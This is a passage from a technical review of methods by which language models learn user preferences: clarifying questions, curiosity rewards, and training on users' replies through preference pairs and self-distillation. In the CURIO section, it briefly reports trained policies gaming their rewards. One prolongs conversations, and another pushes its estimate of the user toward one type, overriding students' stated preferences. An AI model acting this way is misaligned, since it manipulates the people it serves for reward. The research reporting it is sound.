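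Ordinary reasoning models didn't find this balance on their own. With more reasoning effort, they generally asked for less clarification, apparently because they spent the effort on writing a better answer.

REVOIR considers only one question at a time. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question with little value of its own can make a useful follow-up possible. For example, a model that learns the summary is for a presentation might then ask how many slides there will be.

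### What assistance games add

A model has a reason to make these comparisons only if it treats the user's goal as unknown. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues built this into the assistance game, which they introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an assistant share one reward, but only the person knows the goal it depends on. In inverse reward design, the engineer states an objective once. In an assistance game, the two can keep exchanging information while they act. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write the shared reward for a conversation as

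$$R = G(s,\theta) - C$$

where $G$ is how well the final result $s$ meets the user's goal $\theta$, and $C$ is the effort the conversation costs the user. Since the assistant earns $G$ only by meeting a goal it doesn't know, it benefits from finding out what that goal is.

RLHF usually gives a model no incentive to ask about a user's preferences. The reward model scores one response at a time, so a question gets no credit for improving a later summary. The model learns to ask only if raters happen to like questions.

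In an assistance game, asking a question that carries no penalty can't lower the reward the assistant expects, because the assistant can ignore the answer. But the assistant still needs an accurate model of how people speak, and asking may change how carefully the user reads what follows.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) provides evidence of this change from an experiment with 180 people. Participants used an assistant for decisions such as buying a smart lock, and half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three responses, two of which contained a planted error, such as a two-week wait for installation when the instructions required one week. People who had answered questions felt better understood, but they spent less time reviewing each response (an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 for the others) and accepted more of the faulty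 responses unchanged (52%, compared with 39%).

Some of that gap may be legitimate, because the responses also matched the preferences these people had just given. The share of faulty responses in which people named the error fell only from 38% to 30%, which could be chance. But people who had answered questions named 37% of the errors in parts of the decision the questions hadn't covered, and only 23% of those in parts the questions had covered. Developers who learn from replies should therefore be careful about treating a lack of complaints as approval, especially after the model has asked questions.

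### Rewarding a model for learning about the user

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, train a model to find out about the user instead of calculating the value of each question. Their method, CURIO, adds a second language model, the user model, which reads the conversation after every turn and estimates what type of user is speaking. The policy earns an extra reward when that estimate improves:

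$$r_t = b_{t+1}(u^*) - b_t(u^*)$$

Here $u^*$ is the user's true type and $b_t(u^*)$ is the probability the user model assigns it at turn $t$. (The full version also discounts later turns slightly.) If that probability goes from 50% to 70% to 90%, the policy receives a reward of 0.2 twice, and nothing for further turns at 90%. The total depends only on the first and last estimates, so the policy can't increase it by prolonging the conversation. Rewards of this form don't change which policy is best, but they can make it easier to learn, because the policy gets a signal during the conversation instead of only at the end.

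In the exercise experiment, the policy played a health adviser who recommended one of eight exercise strategies to a simulated user. Each user had a backstory based on 20 attributes, and a fixed rule determined the right strategy, such as a team sport for someone outgoing who likes being outdoors. The starting model chose the right strategy 54% of the time. Training with a reward only at the end of the conversation raised this to 68.5%, and adding the reward for improved estimates raised it to 87.5%.

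In the education experiment, the policy taught simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. Gemini compared the policy's conversations with those of a model trained without the extra reward, and judged which suited the student better and which was better overall. The table shows how often each version of CURIO won.

| What the extra reward measured | Suited the student better | Better overall |
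|---|---|---|
| Current accuracy, paid every turn | 92% | 13% |
| Improvement in the logarithm of accuracy | 76% | 54% |
| Improvement in accuracy | 57% | 28% |
| Drop in entropy | 48% | 35% |
| Size of the change in belief | 7% | 1% |

The version rewarded every turn for its current accuracy suited students best, but it learned to prolong conversations. Only the logarithmic version did better on both measures.

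Information gain can be a poor training target, as the last two rows show, even though it is a sensible way to choose a question. The entropy reward rises with certainty, whether or not the estimate is right. The policy trained on it learned to push the user model toward one type, and the teacher insisted on hands-on activities with students who had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". When the reward was the size of the change in belief, the policy learned to cause sharp swings in the estimate from one turn to the next.

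Accuracy rewards avoided these failures because they depend on the user's true type, which Wan and colleagues knew because they had created the users. For real users, they suggest training the user model on people's behavior and final choices, such as clicks. A developer would then still need evidence from outside the conversation to teach a model to ask about preferences during it.

### A dialogue that helps people decide

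All of these methods assume the user already has an answer. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, start from psychological research suggesting that people facing an unfamiliar choice often construct their preferences as they think about it. Their system tries to help users construct these preferences and to record them.

A person first comments on a varied set of examples of an agent's behavior, explaining, say, why one seems disrespectful. The language model GPT-3.5 then lists features the person may be using to decide, along with others they might consider. The person responds and can revise their earlier comments if their view has changed. The next question is about the example that is hardest for the system to classify. The whole transcript then becomes the context for a language model that judges new behavior as this person would.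 Blair and colleagues call this a verbal reward model. It needs no training on the person's answers, and two people with different ideas of respect get different reward models.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples among other agents' orchards was behaving respectfully. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The researchers compared the reflective system with a version that collected explained examples without the dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on 30 labels.

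| Method | Respect (balanced accuracy) | Car dilemmas (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples, no dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue helped in both studies, but the second result is weak (nine people, p = 0.05). Explicit labels did worse when people disagreed about what respect means and better when their views were more alike.

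The dialogue needed only four to six examples but took an average of 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. Labeling 30 cases would take seven or eight minutes, judging by how long participants took to label all 50 test cases. But they labeled those after the dialogue, and might have been slower without it.

### Do the questions create the preferences?

If people form preferences while answering, the questions may create the preferences they are meant to discover. The formula for information gain doesn't account for this, because it treats $\theta$ as fixed. A question that led every user to want charts would remove the full bit of uncertainty, just as a question that revealed what they already wanted would.

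Some evidence supports this worry. In interviews after Blair and colleagues' first study, five of the 21 participants said the system's suggestions had prompted them to rethink what respect meant. Participants labeled the test cases after the dialogue, so if the system had supplied some of their criteria, the transcript would predict their labels well for that reason alone.

Li and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none. People who had answered GPT-4's questions judged the test cases much like people who had only written a paragraph. But the researchers compared the share of people who said yes to each case, so they would have missed individual changes that canceled out. Writing a paragraph may also change what a person thinks.

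Blair and colleagues answer that reflection is part of having a considered preference. Someone who has never wondered whether an agent should clear garbage before picking apples may have no settled view to report. Asking for a rating wouldn't avoid this problem, since raters can also make up an answer on the spot. In Li and colleagues' study, one person wrote that email addresses should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted an example ending in ".edu". The later judgment seems the better guide to what that person wanted, even though the example prompted it.

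This is a good reason to ask questions that help people notice what they care about, but it doesn't justify every preference that comes out of a dialogue. In the car study, only one of the nine participants revised their comments, so the dialogue probably helped mainly by getting people to explain views they already held. In the respect study, seven of 21 did, and it is harder to tell whether their revisions came from reflection or from the system's influence. A developer could test for influence by giving people different suggestions at random. If people adopted whichever criterion they were shown, such as "clears garbage first" or "stays in its own orchard", the preferences would be coming largely from the system.

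## Turning replies into labels and preference pairs

Most of the evidence of user preferences in existing logs comes from replies to the model's responses, but training methods built for ratings can't use those replies directly. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs responses marked good or bad, DPO needs pairs with one response marked better, and RLHF needs a score. Researchers have converted replies into all three, and these conversions vary in how much of the user's feedback they keep. For example, if a user responds to a summary with "Shorter, and keep the figures", researchers can record only a thumbs down, or they can pair the original with a shorter summary that includes the figures and train the model to prefer the new one.

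### Keeping only the polarity

The simplest conversion treats praise as a thumbs up and a complaint as a thumbs down. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models of different sizes to imitate 8,448 responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M that Mixtral had labeled as drawing praise. An annotator compared 100 pairs of answers for each size without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model's answer in 69%, 81.5% and 77% of the pairs, from the smallest model to the largest.

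Most of this improvement had little to do with praise. The three models had only learned to continue text, so almost any examples of a chatbot answering questions would have helped them. When the researchers trained the largest model on the same number of random responses from the same logs, GPT-4 preferred it to the untrained version 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised responses. The advantage of praised responses over random ones was four points when measured with one reward model and six with another.

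Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used KTO to train the model away from responses that users had called wrong, whether or not they had offered a correction. This added another one to four points, depending on the judge.

Liu and colleagues tried the same approach on Vicuna 7B, which other researchers had already trained as a chatbot. GPT-4 judged its answers on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the test, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly changed, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M and to 24.3 with feedback from WildChat. The method did help Mistral 7B, the largest model Don-Yehiya and colleagues had used. Polarity may therefore be most useful for turning a raw model into a chatbot, which developers can already do in other ways.

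Some of the labels are also wrong. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that first uses a language model to check whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. The system discards sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort, and gives only clear verdicts a score of 0, 20, 80 or 100. This should remove many false labels, but a score of 20 for an eight-paragraph summary still doesn't show whether the next one should be shorter, simpler or more accurate.

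### Scoring a response by the replies it makes likely

Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, reverse the process. They don't collect replies at all, and instead have a language model estimate how likely a satisfied or dissatisfied reply would be after a given response. They wrote ten positive and ten negative replies for each of three qualities: whether the response is understandable, whether it is engaging, and whether it follows instructions. One pair of replies is "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!" For each quality, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

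$$s(y) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \log p(u_j^+ \mid x, y) \;-\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \log p(u_j^- \mid x, y)$$

where $u_j^+$ and $u_j^-$ are the positive and negative replies and $p$ is the probability the language model gives to each. The final score is the average over the three qualities.

Suppose we use a single pair of replies. After the three-paragraph summary, the log probability of "That makes perfect sense!" is −8 and that of "That makes no sense!" is −11, so the score is the difference, 3. After the eight-paragraph summary, they are −9 and −10, so the score is 1. The short summary scores higher, so the method labels it as preferred.

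The formula for praise and punishment that Jeon and colleagues proposed helps explain why this could work. If a user can only praise or criticize a response, the formula gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{praise})}{P(\text{criticism})} = \beta\,\big(r(y) - r(y_{\text{expected}})\big)$$

With one positive and one negative reply, the left-hand side equals the score above. The response the user expected is the same for both summaries, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other, leaving the difference in latent reward multiplied by $\beta$. The score would therefore rank responses as the user does if the language model predicts users' replies accurately.

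Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight collections of preference pairs. With Llama 3 8B as the simulated user, the score picked the response that people had preferred 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the probability that the same model gave to the response itself reached only 56.3%. The best reward model they tested, trained on about a million annotated pairs, reached 76.3%.

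Both kinds of reply were necessary, because accuracy fell to 54.7% with only the positive replies and 57.5% with only the negative ones. Some responses probably make any short remark more likely, and the subtraction removes that effect.

Accuracy rose to 71.0% when the researchers first trained the simulated user on 100,000 written comments about responses. They took the comments from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 evaluates responses, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them in a user's voice. They used these comments instead of real replies because real conversations are noisy and expensive to clean.

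To improve a chatbot, Zhang and colleagues had it write several responses to each of 100,000 prompts. They paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest and trained the chatbot on the pairs with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for judges' bias toward longer answers, Llama 3's win rate rose from 28.7% to 33.2%. Pairs chosen by the best reward model raised it to about 41%. Qwen2 7B, another open model, got slightly worse except when the researchers used the simulated user trained on comments. These results show that a language model can predict to some extent which responses would please people. Because the method uses no real replies, it remains unclear what developers could learn from them.

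### Writing the response the user wanted

To use the content of a reply, a system has to work out what the user wanted and produce a response that provides it. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to do this for WildChat. GPT-4 searched 148,715 conversations for satisfied and dissatisfied replies, using 18 criteria such as gratitude, factual errors and insufficient detail. It then summarized what the user seemed to prefer, such as concise and direct answers, and answered the original request again with that summary in its instructions. This produced 20,281 pairs, each with the new answer as the preferred response and the one the user had complained about as the rejected response.

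The 18 criteria draw partly on explicit ratings, since they are adapted from an earlier system that derived them from conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or down. GPT-4's labels agreed moderately well with those of human annotators (kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction).

Shi and colleagues then checked 500 pairs, again with GPT-4 as the judge. When GPT-4 saw only the conversation, it often preferred the answer written without the user's preferences. When it also had those preferences as a checklist, it favored the new answer in over 70% of the pairs. Smaller models that wrote their own new answers succeeded only about half the time, so for those models the researchers kept only the pairs that passed the checklist.

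Training on WildFeedback improved all three models tested, but training without users' feedback did almost as well. For Phi 3, a small model from Microsoft, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.3% to 34.9% with WildFeedback. It rose to 32.5% with prompts from UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 wrote two answers and picked the better one. Llama 3 also did two points better with WildFeedback than with UltraFeedback, while Qwen 2 did about one point worse when GPT-4 wrote the answers and about four points better when Qwen wrote its own. The two datasets contain different prompts, so these differences may not come from the feedback.

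*DRIFT* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) uses WildFeedback's labels but doesn't need GPT-4 to write better answers. It first trains the model on 491 cases in which a user complained about one response and was satisfied with a later one, teaching it to prefer the later one. It then pairs each response that drew a complaint with a new response from the same model, which is given the complaint and an instruction to improve. The model is trained on these pairs with DPO, and the improved model writes new responses for the next round.

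After two rounds, the WildBench score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had risen from 48.7 to 51.7. A competing method, SPIN, instead pairs responses that satisfied users, as the preferred ones, with the model's own responses, as the rejected ones. It lowered the score to 37.9. This supports the researchers' view that complaints are more useful than praise, at least for a model that may already write better answers than the ones users praised.

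The content of the complaints contributed very little, however. The model still scored 51.0 when Wang and colleagues had it write new responses from the original prompt, without the complaint or the instruction to improve. *DRIFT* therefore uses complaints mainly to find bad responses. Even that may matter less than it seems, because the rejected responses came from older versions of ChatGPT, and the model might gain from learning to avoid their style whether or not a user had complained. The model improved by similar amounts when trained on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores replaced the complaints. Training with random ChatGPT responses as the rejected ones would show how much the complaints add.

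### Rewrites that depend on the persona

Jin and colleagues use more of the reply and also take into account who wrote it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations from 1,268 WildChat users. To avoid training on ChatGPT's outputs, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama generate new responses, then rewrite them based on the users' feedback. But the users had been reacting to ChatGPT's responses, so a complaint about an eight-paragraph summary may now follow a summary with only three paragraphs.

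The researchers also added each user's persona, $p$, which listed up to five preferences, to the DPO objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x, p)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y^+$ is the revision, $y^-$ is the response it replaces, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Without $p$, this is ordinary DPO. Suppose two users ask for a summary of the same report, then one asks for a shorter version and the other asks for more detail. Ordinary DPO would train the model on contradictory preferences for the same prompt. With the personas included, the model can learn to write a short summary for the first user and a long one for the second.

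Many requests get no feedback, so Jin and colleagues developed a second method for them, called user-based rewards. Llama generates 64 responses to a request, and a reward model scores them based on the persona. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair. Users' replies affect the scores only by shaping the persona.

To test both methods, the researchers set aside the last five conversations of each of 100 users. At every turn, OpenAI's o3 compared the model's response with ChatGPT's original one, considering how well each fit the preferences o3 had inferred from the user's earlier conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won in this test, called WildChat UserEval.

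| Training | Model doesn't see the persona | Model sees the persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| New responses written without the reply | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| Rewrites based on the reply | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| User-based rewards | 51.3% | 52.5% |

Rewrites based on replies did best overall. The most informative comparison is with the second row, where Llama answered the same prompts again without seeing its earlier response or the user's reply. Answering again accounts for about 14 of the 20 points gained when the model doesn't see the persona, and the reply adds about six more.

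Seeing the persona helped the model trained on rewrites but not the untrained model, which suggests that training taught the model to use it. The advantage of rewrites was also largest on personalization, where o3 judged only how well a response fitted the persona. The model trained on rewrites won 62.5% of those comparisons, against 54.6% for the version trained on responses written without the reply.

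On benchmarks with no particular user, replies made almost no difference. After correction for length, the model trained on rewrites won 35.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and the version trained without the reply won 34.7%. User-based rewards reached 77.9%, and rewards that ignored the persona reached 77.0%.

The gains also depended heavily on a reward model. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that scored lower than the original response. They also removed pairs if the original was short or scored very poorly, or if the two scores were far apart, because such pairs often come from unclear prompts. Training on rewrites improved WildChat UserEval results by 23.4 points with these filters (22.4 in their main results) and by 2.5 points without them. On standard benchmarks, the improvement was 17.7 points with the filters and 3.3 without.

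Reward models such as Athene-RM-8B, the one used here, usually learn from explicit ratings, so these results don't show that replies can replace ratings. The reply suggests a change, and the reward model's prediction of what raters like determines whether the change is kept. A rewrite that this user likes but most raters would consider worse is likely to be discarded, unless the persona already explains the user's preference.

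Ten people also compared responses at 50 turns each, without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, and the one trained with user-based rewards to the original 74.0% of the time. This makes it unlikely that o3's judgments were just unusual. But the ten people were judging on behalf of users they had never met, much as paid raters do.

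A model trained on conversations with all 1,268 users did better than one trained on the same amount of data from only ten. DPO did better than training the model to imitate the preferred responses, probably because imitation doesn't show the model what to avoid.

Jin and colleagues also applied rewriting to mathematics. A simulated user pointed out the first wrong step in a solution, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and Llama revised the solution. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, the simulated user knew which step was wrong because human annotators had marked every step right or wrong, so its comments were explicit ratings phrased as conversation. Actual users would miss some errors and object to some correct steps.

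### Judging a revision with and without the reply

Liu and colleagues tested the content of replies without a filter or personas, and their results were much less encouraging. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, improve responses that had drawn complaints, either by answering the user's prompt from scratch or by revising the original response using the complaint.

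A reward model then compared the answers, either with only the prompt or with both the prompt and the user's reply, which contained the user's next request. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first answer named in each row.

| Comparison | LMSYS, reply shown | LMSYS, reply hidden | WildChat, reply shown | WildChat, reply hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from scratch against the original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
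| Revision against the original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Revision against the answer from scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
| Chatbot's next response in the log against the original | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |

The second row shows how much the judge's verdict depends on seeing the user's reply. On WildChat, the revision beat the original 84% of the time when the judge saw the reply, but lost more often than it won when the judge didn't. The judge compared the same answers in both conditions, so the revisions must have been responding to something in the reply that wasn't in the prompt. If the prompt is "Summarize this report", a judge may well prefer eight thorough paragraphs to three. Once the judge reads the reply "Shorter, and keep the figures", the three-paragraph version becomes the better answer. Shi and colleagues' checklist had the same effect on GPT-4.

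The third row is stronger evidence against using content. Even when the judge had information about what the user wanted, it slightly preferred answers from a model that lacked it. Perhaps the revisions kept some faults of the weak responses they started from, while the answers written from scratch avoided them. The reward model may also have given the second message too little weight. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

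The last row compares the original chatbots' first response with their next one, written after the user complained. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the second response was better only 58% of the time, even when judged by what the user had just asked for. A system that assumes the second response gave the user what they wanted would therefore often be wrong.

Liu and colleagues then trained two models to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers, using 20,000 conversations for each version. The scores are averages over five training runs, and WildBench scores can be negative.

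| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS: random prompts, from scratch | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: prompts that drew complaints, from scratch | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: prompts that drew complaints, revisions | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat: random prompts, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
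| WildChat: prompts that drew complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat: prompts that drew complaints, revisions | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, revisions did better than answers from scratch in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth. On WildBench, they did worse in all four, and Mistral lost about 20 points with WildChat data. Complaints didn't reliably identify useful prompts, since random prompts did as well or better on WildBench. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model.

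Liu and colleagues suggest that feedback may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Another possibility they offer is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to look for unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely. The second explanation fits the pairwise results better, because the revisions included things the prompts hadn't asked for. WildBench prompts also leave the model less to guess because they are longer, averaging about 500 tokens compared with about 90 for MT-Bench.

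Jin and colleagues' filter may partly explain why their results differ from Liu and colleagues'. In Liu and colleagues' WildChat data, 54% of revisions lost to the original when the judge didn't see the reply, and the filter would probably have removed many of these. Jin and colleagues also showed the model a persona during training that could account for an unusual revision, and their main test judged responses against the user's preferences. Liu and colleagues trained their models to produce the revision from the prompt alone, then tested them on other people's prompts.

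### Wishes the prompt never contained

Suppose ten users ask for a summary of a report and each gets eight paragraphs. Three ask for something shorter, and seven are satisfied and leave. A system that learns from rewrites gets three preference pairs, all favoring the short summary. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a larger reward gap always fits these pairs better, so training keeps pushing the model toward short summaries. If all ten users had compared the two versions, the long one would have won seven to three, and the fitted reward gap would have been 0.85 in its favor.

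Shi and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Dissatisfied users are about twice as likely to give feedback in words, so WildFeedback may overrepresent the preferences of a minority.

*UPSHIFT* (2026) states formally the assumption behind learning from replies. If $R_u(y, x)$ is how satisfied user $u$ is with response $y$ to request $x$, then on average, after a reply with feedback,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_u(y_{\text{new}}, x) - R_u(y_{\text{old}}, x)\big] > 0$$

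This is plausible, since people usually give feedback to get a response they will like more. But the formula is about user $u$, and a developer who updates the shared weights needs the new response to be better on average for all users who might send $x$. *UPSHIFT* notes that a reply may move the task forward instead of correcting the response, and that the user's goals may change. In those cases, the new response may be no better for the original request, even for the same person.

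What a model should learn from a reply depends on whether it could have anticipated the user's wish. A user who says a report is for a board meeting in ten minutes shouldn't have to ask for brevity. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) has a separate category for such cases, where the assistant could have inferred an unstated constraint from the user's profile, the context or common sense. Training on these replies can make the model better at reading prompts. But if nothing distinguishes the users who want a short summary from those who want a long one, the model can only learn how common each wish is among people who complain.

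Checking that a reply is relevant can still let through requests that apply to only one user. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) has a language model turn replies into instructions, such as "use three paragraphs", and ignore small talk and new questions. A follow-up request to make a pasta recipe vegan would pass this check because it concerns the recipe the user asked for. Training on the revised recipe would then teach the model to leave out the cheese for everyone.

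Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. Let $V(x)$ be the set of responses that fully satisfy the original request, and let $V(x; c)$ be those that also satisfy a point $c$ in the user's reply. If the two sets are the same, the point is a Fix, and the model should learn it as a default because every fully satisfactory response already meets it. If $V(x; c)$ is smaller but not empty, the point is a Spec, which only selects among responses that were already acceptable. Anything unclear, contradictory or unrelated to the task is Null, and the model learns nothing from it.

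"Shorter" is therefore a Fix if the user had asked for three paragraphs and a Spec if they hadn't mentioned length. A reply can contain both. For example, if the user had asked for a summary with all the sales numbers and the model left some out, a reply asking for the missing numbers and a cooking analogy would contain a Fix (the numbers) and a Spec (the analogy).

Li and colleagues train a separate add-on to the weights for each kind. The first learns Fixes through self-distillation, in which a model learns to answer as if it had already seen the feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* applies the same technique to whole replies. The second add-on reads the request and the first add-on's response, then either leaves the response alone or suggests a refinement.

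This should keep one person's taste for cooking analogies from affecting every explanation. But the second add-on receives only the request and the response, so it can't predict which of ten users with the same prompt would like an analogy. The test also relies on the language model to judge what the original request required, and people disagree about such judgments, as in the example of the funnier wedding toast.

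Jin and colleagues' personas supply some of the missing information, but only about lasting preferences. For example, a persona may record that a user likes short summaries, but not that the user wants a long one this time for a colleague who needs all the details. A preference pair built from that request would train the model to give long summaries to someone who usually dislikes them.

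## Training a model toward the answer it gives after seeing the reply

The methods described so far need something besides the user's reply, such as a label for its polarity, a rewritten response, or a reward model to check the rewrite. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, by Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, describes a method that needs none of these. It relies on language models' existing ability to improve an answer after reading a reply. For example, a model that reads "Shorter, and keep the figures" can usually write a better summary than its first one. The method trains the model to give the improved kind of answer before it has seen any reply.

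The hindsight policy is the model that has read the reply. It has the same weights as the ordinary policy, but its prompt also contains the reply, labeled as a future message from the user, and an instruction to use the reply as a guide. If $x$ is the conversation up to the latest request and $o$ is the reply, the ordinary policy is $\pi(y \mid x)$ and the hindsight policy is $\pi(y \mid x, o)$.

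The hindsight policy doesn't write a new response. The researchers use it to recompute the probability of each token (the fragments of text that a model writes one at a time) in the response the user received. The token-level advantage is the change in log probability:

$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

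### A complaint, token by token

In one of the researchers' examples, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Token | Ordinary policy | Hindsight policy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 90% | 95% | +0.05 |
| , | 60% | 5% | −2.48 |
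| water | 80% | 70% | −0.13 |
| is | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| wet | 97% | 97% | 0 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma, where the model continued instead of stopping. The probabilities of the later words hardly change, because "water is wet" is the obvious way to continue after "YES," whether or not the model has seen the complaint. Standard reinforcement learning from a single score gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a thumbs down would penalize the correct "YES" as much as the comma.

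The training loss adds up the gap between the two policies at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

The weights are $\theta$, and the bar means that the hindsight policy stays fixed during each update, so only the ordinary policy changes. Suppose the model can either write a comma after "YES" or stop. The ordinary policy gives the comma 60% and stopping 40%, while the hindsight policy gives them 5% and 95%. The loss at this position is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.95), or 1.14, and training lowers it by moving probability from the comma to stopping. In practice, the researchers use only the token that appears at each position, which produces the same update on average for a given reply.

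The full procedure has four steps, which repeat throughout a conversation:

1. The model writes a response and records the probability of each token.
2. The user replies. If they leave instead, there is no update.
3. The system adds the reply to the prompt and recomputes the probabilities of the same tokens.
4. The system updates the weights using the advantages, and the updated model answers the next message.

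This is cheaper than rewriting, because recomputing probabilities takes much less time than generating text.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced the technique in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. They used it on programming problems, with error messages and failed tests in place of user replies. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, solved 48.8% of the problems when trained this way, compared with 41.2% when trained with a method that learned only from a score. The technique still beat that method when they gave every token in a response the same averaged advantage, so the content of the feedback helped, as did judging each token separately. They warn that a model may not be able to learn from misleading feedback. This is a bigger risk with users, whose complaints are more likely to be mistaken than error messages are.

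### Training on logged conversations

To test the method on real replies, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a part of WildChat that Shi and colleagues had selected because it contained user feedback. About 14,000 of its conversations included a follow-up message. These gave around 50,000 interactions, each consisting of the conversation so far, a response and the user's next message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the responses, so the models in training learned from reactions to other models' responses. The researchers acknowledge that this only approximates learning from a model's own conversations.

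The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3, an open model. IFEval tests whether a response follows checkable instructions, the hard prompts from ArenaHard cover math and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Self-distillation on WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
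| Self-distillation on random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Self-distillation on WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Imitating WildFeedback's responses | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test, including creative writing, where its score rose from 13.7 to 16.2. Most of the gains are small, though, and the researchers give no margins of error. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so a gain of 1.1 points is about six prompts. Two versions of Olmo 3, another open model, gained 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.

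The smaller Qwen model gained much more on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret replies less reliably. The programming experiments fit this explanation. The method's lead over learning from a score grew with model size, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with the method than with the score.

Research on math problems suggests another possible cause. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* that a hindsight policy, having seen the solution, gives low probability to words like "Wait" and "Maybe", which a model uses when it reconsiders an approach. Training the model toward that policy suppresses the reconsidering along with the words. Qwen3-8B averaged 30.6% on math benchmarks after self-distillation and 57.4% after training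 on whether its answers were correct. Users' replies rarely contain a full solution, so any such effect should be weaker in WildFeedback.

The last row of the table checks whether the gains came from copying ChatGPT. Plain fine-tuning on the logged responses halved Qwen3-4B's score on AlpacaEval 2. This was a weak baseline, because many of the responses came from an older model and had annoyed the people who received them. The researchers didn't compare their method with rewriting.

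Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on random WildChat conversations, compared with 2.6 when trained on the same number selected for feedback. The random conversations also lowered its score on hard prompts by 0.6. So feedback probably accounts for part of the improvement, although the selection also changed which prompts the model trained on. A cleaner test would keep the conversations and shuffle the replies among them. If the scores still rose, little of the improvement would be due to what users had said.

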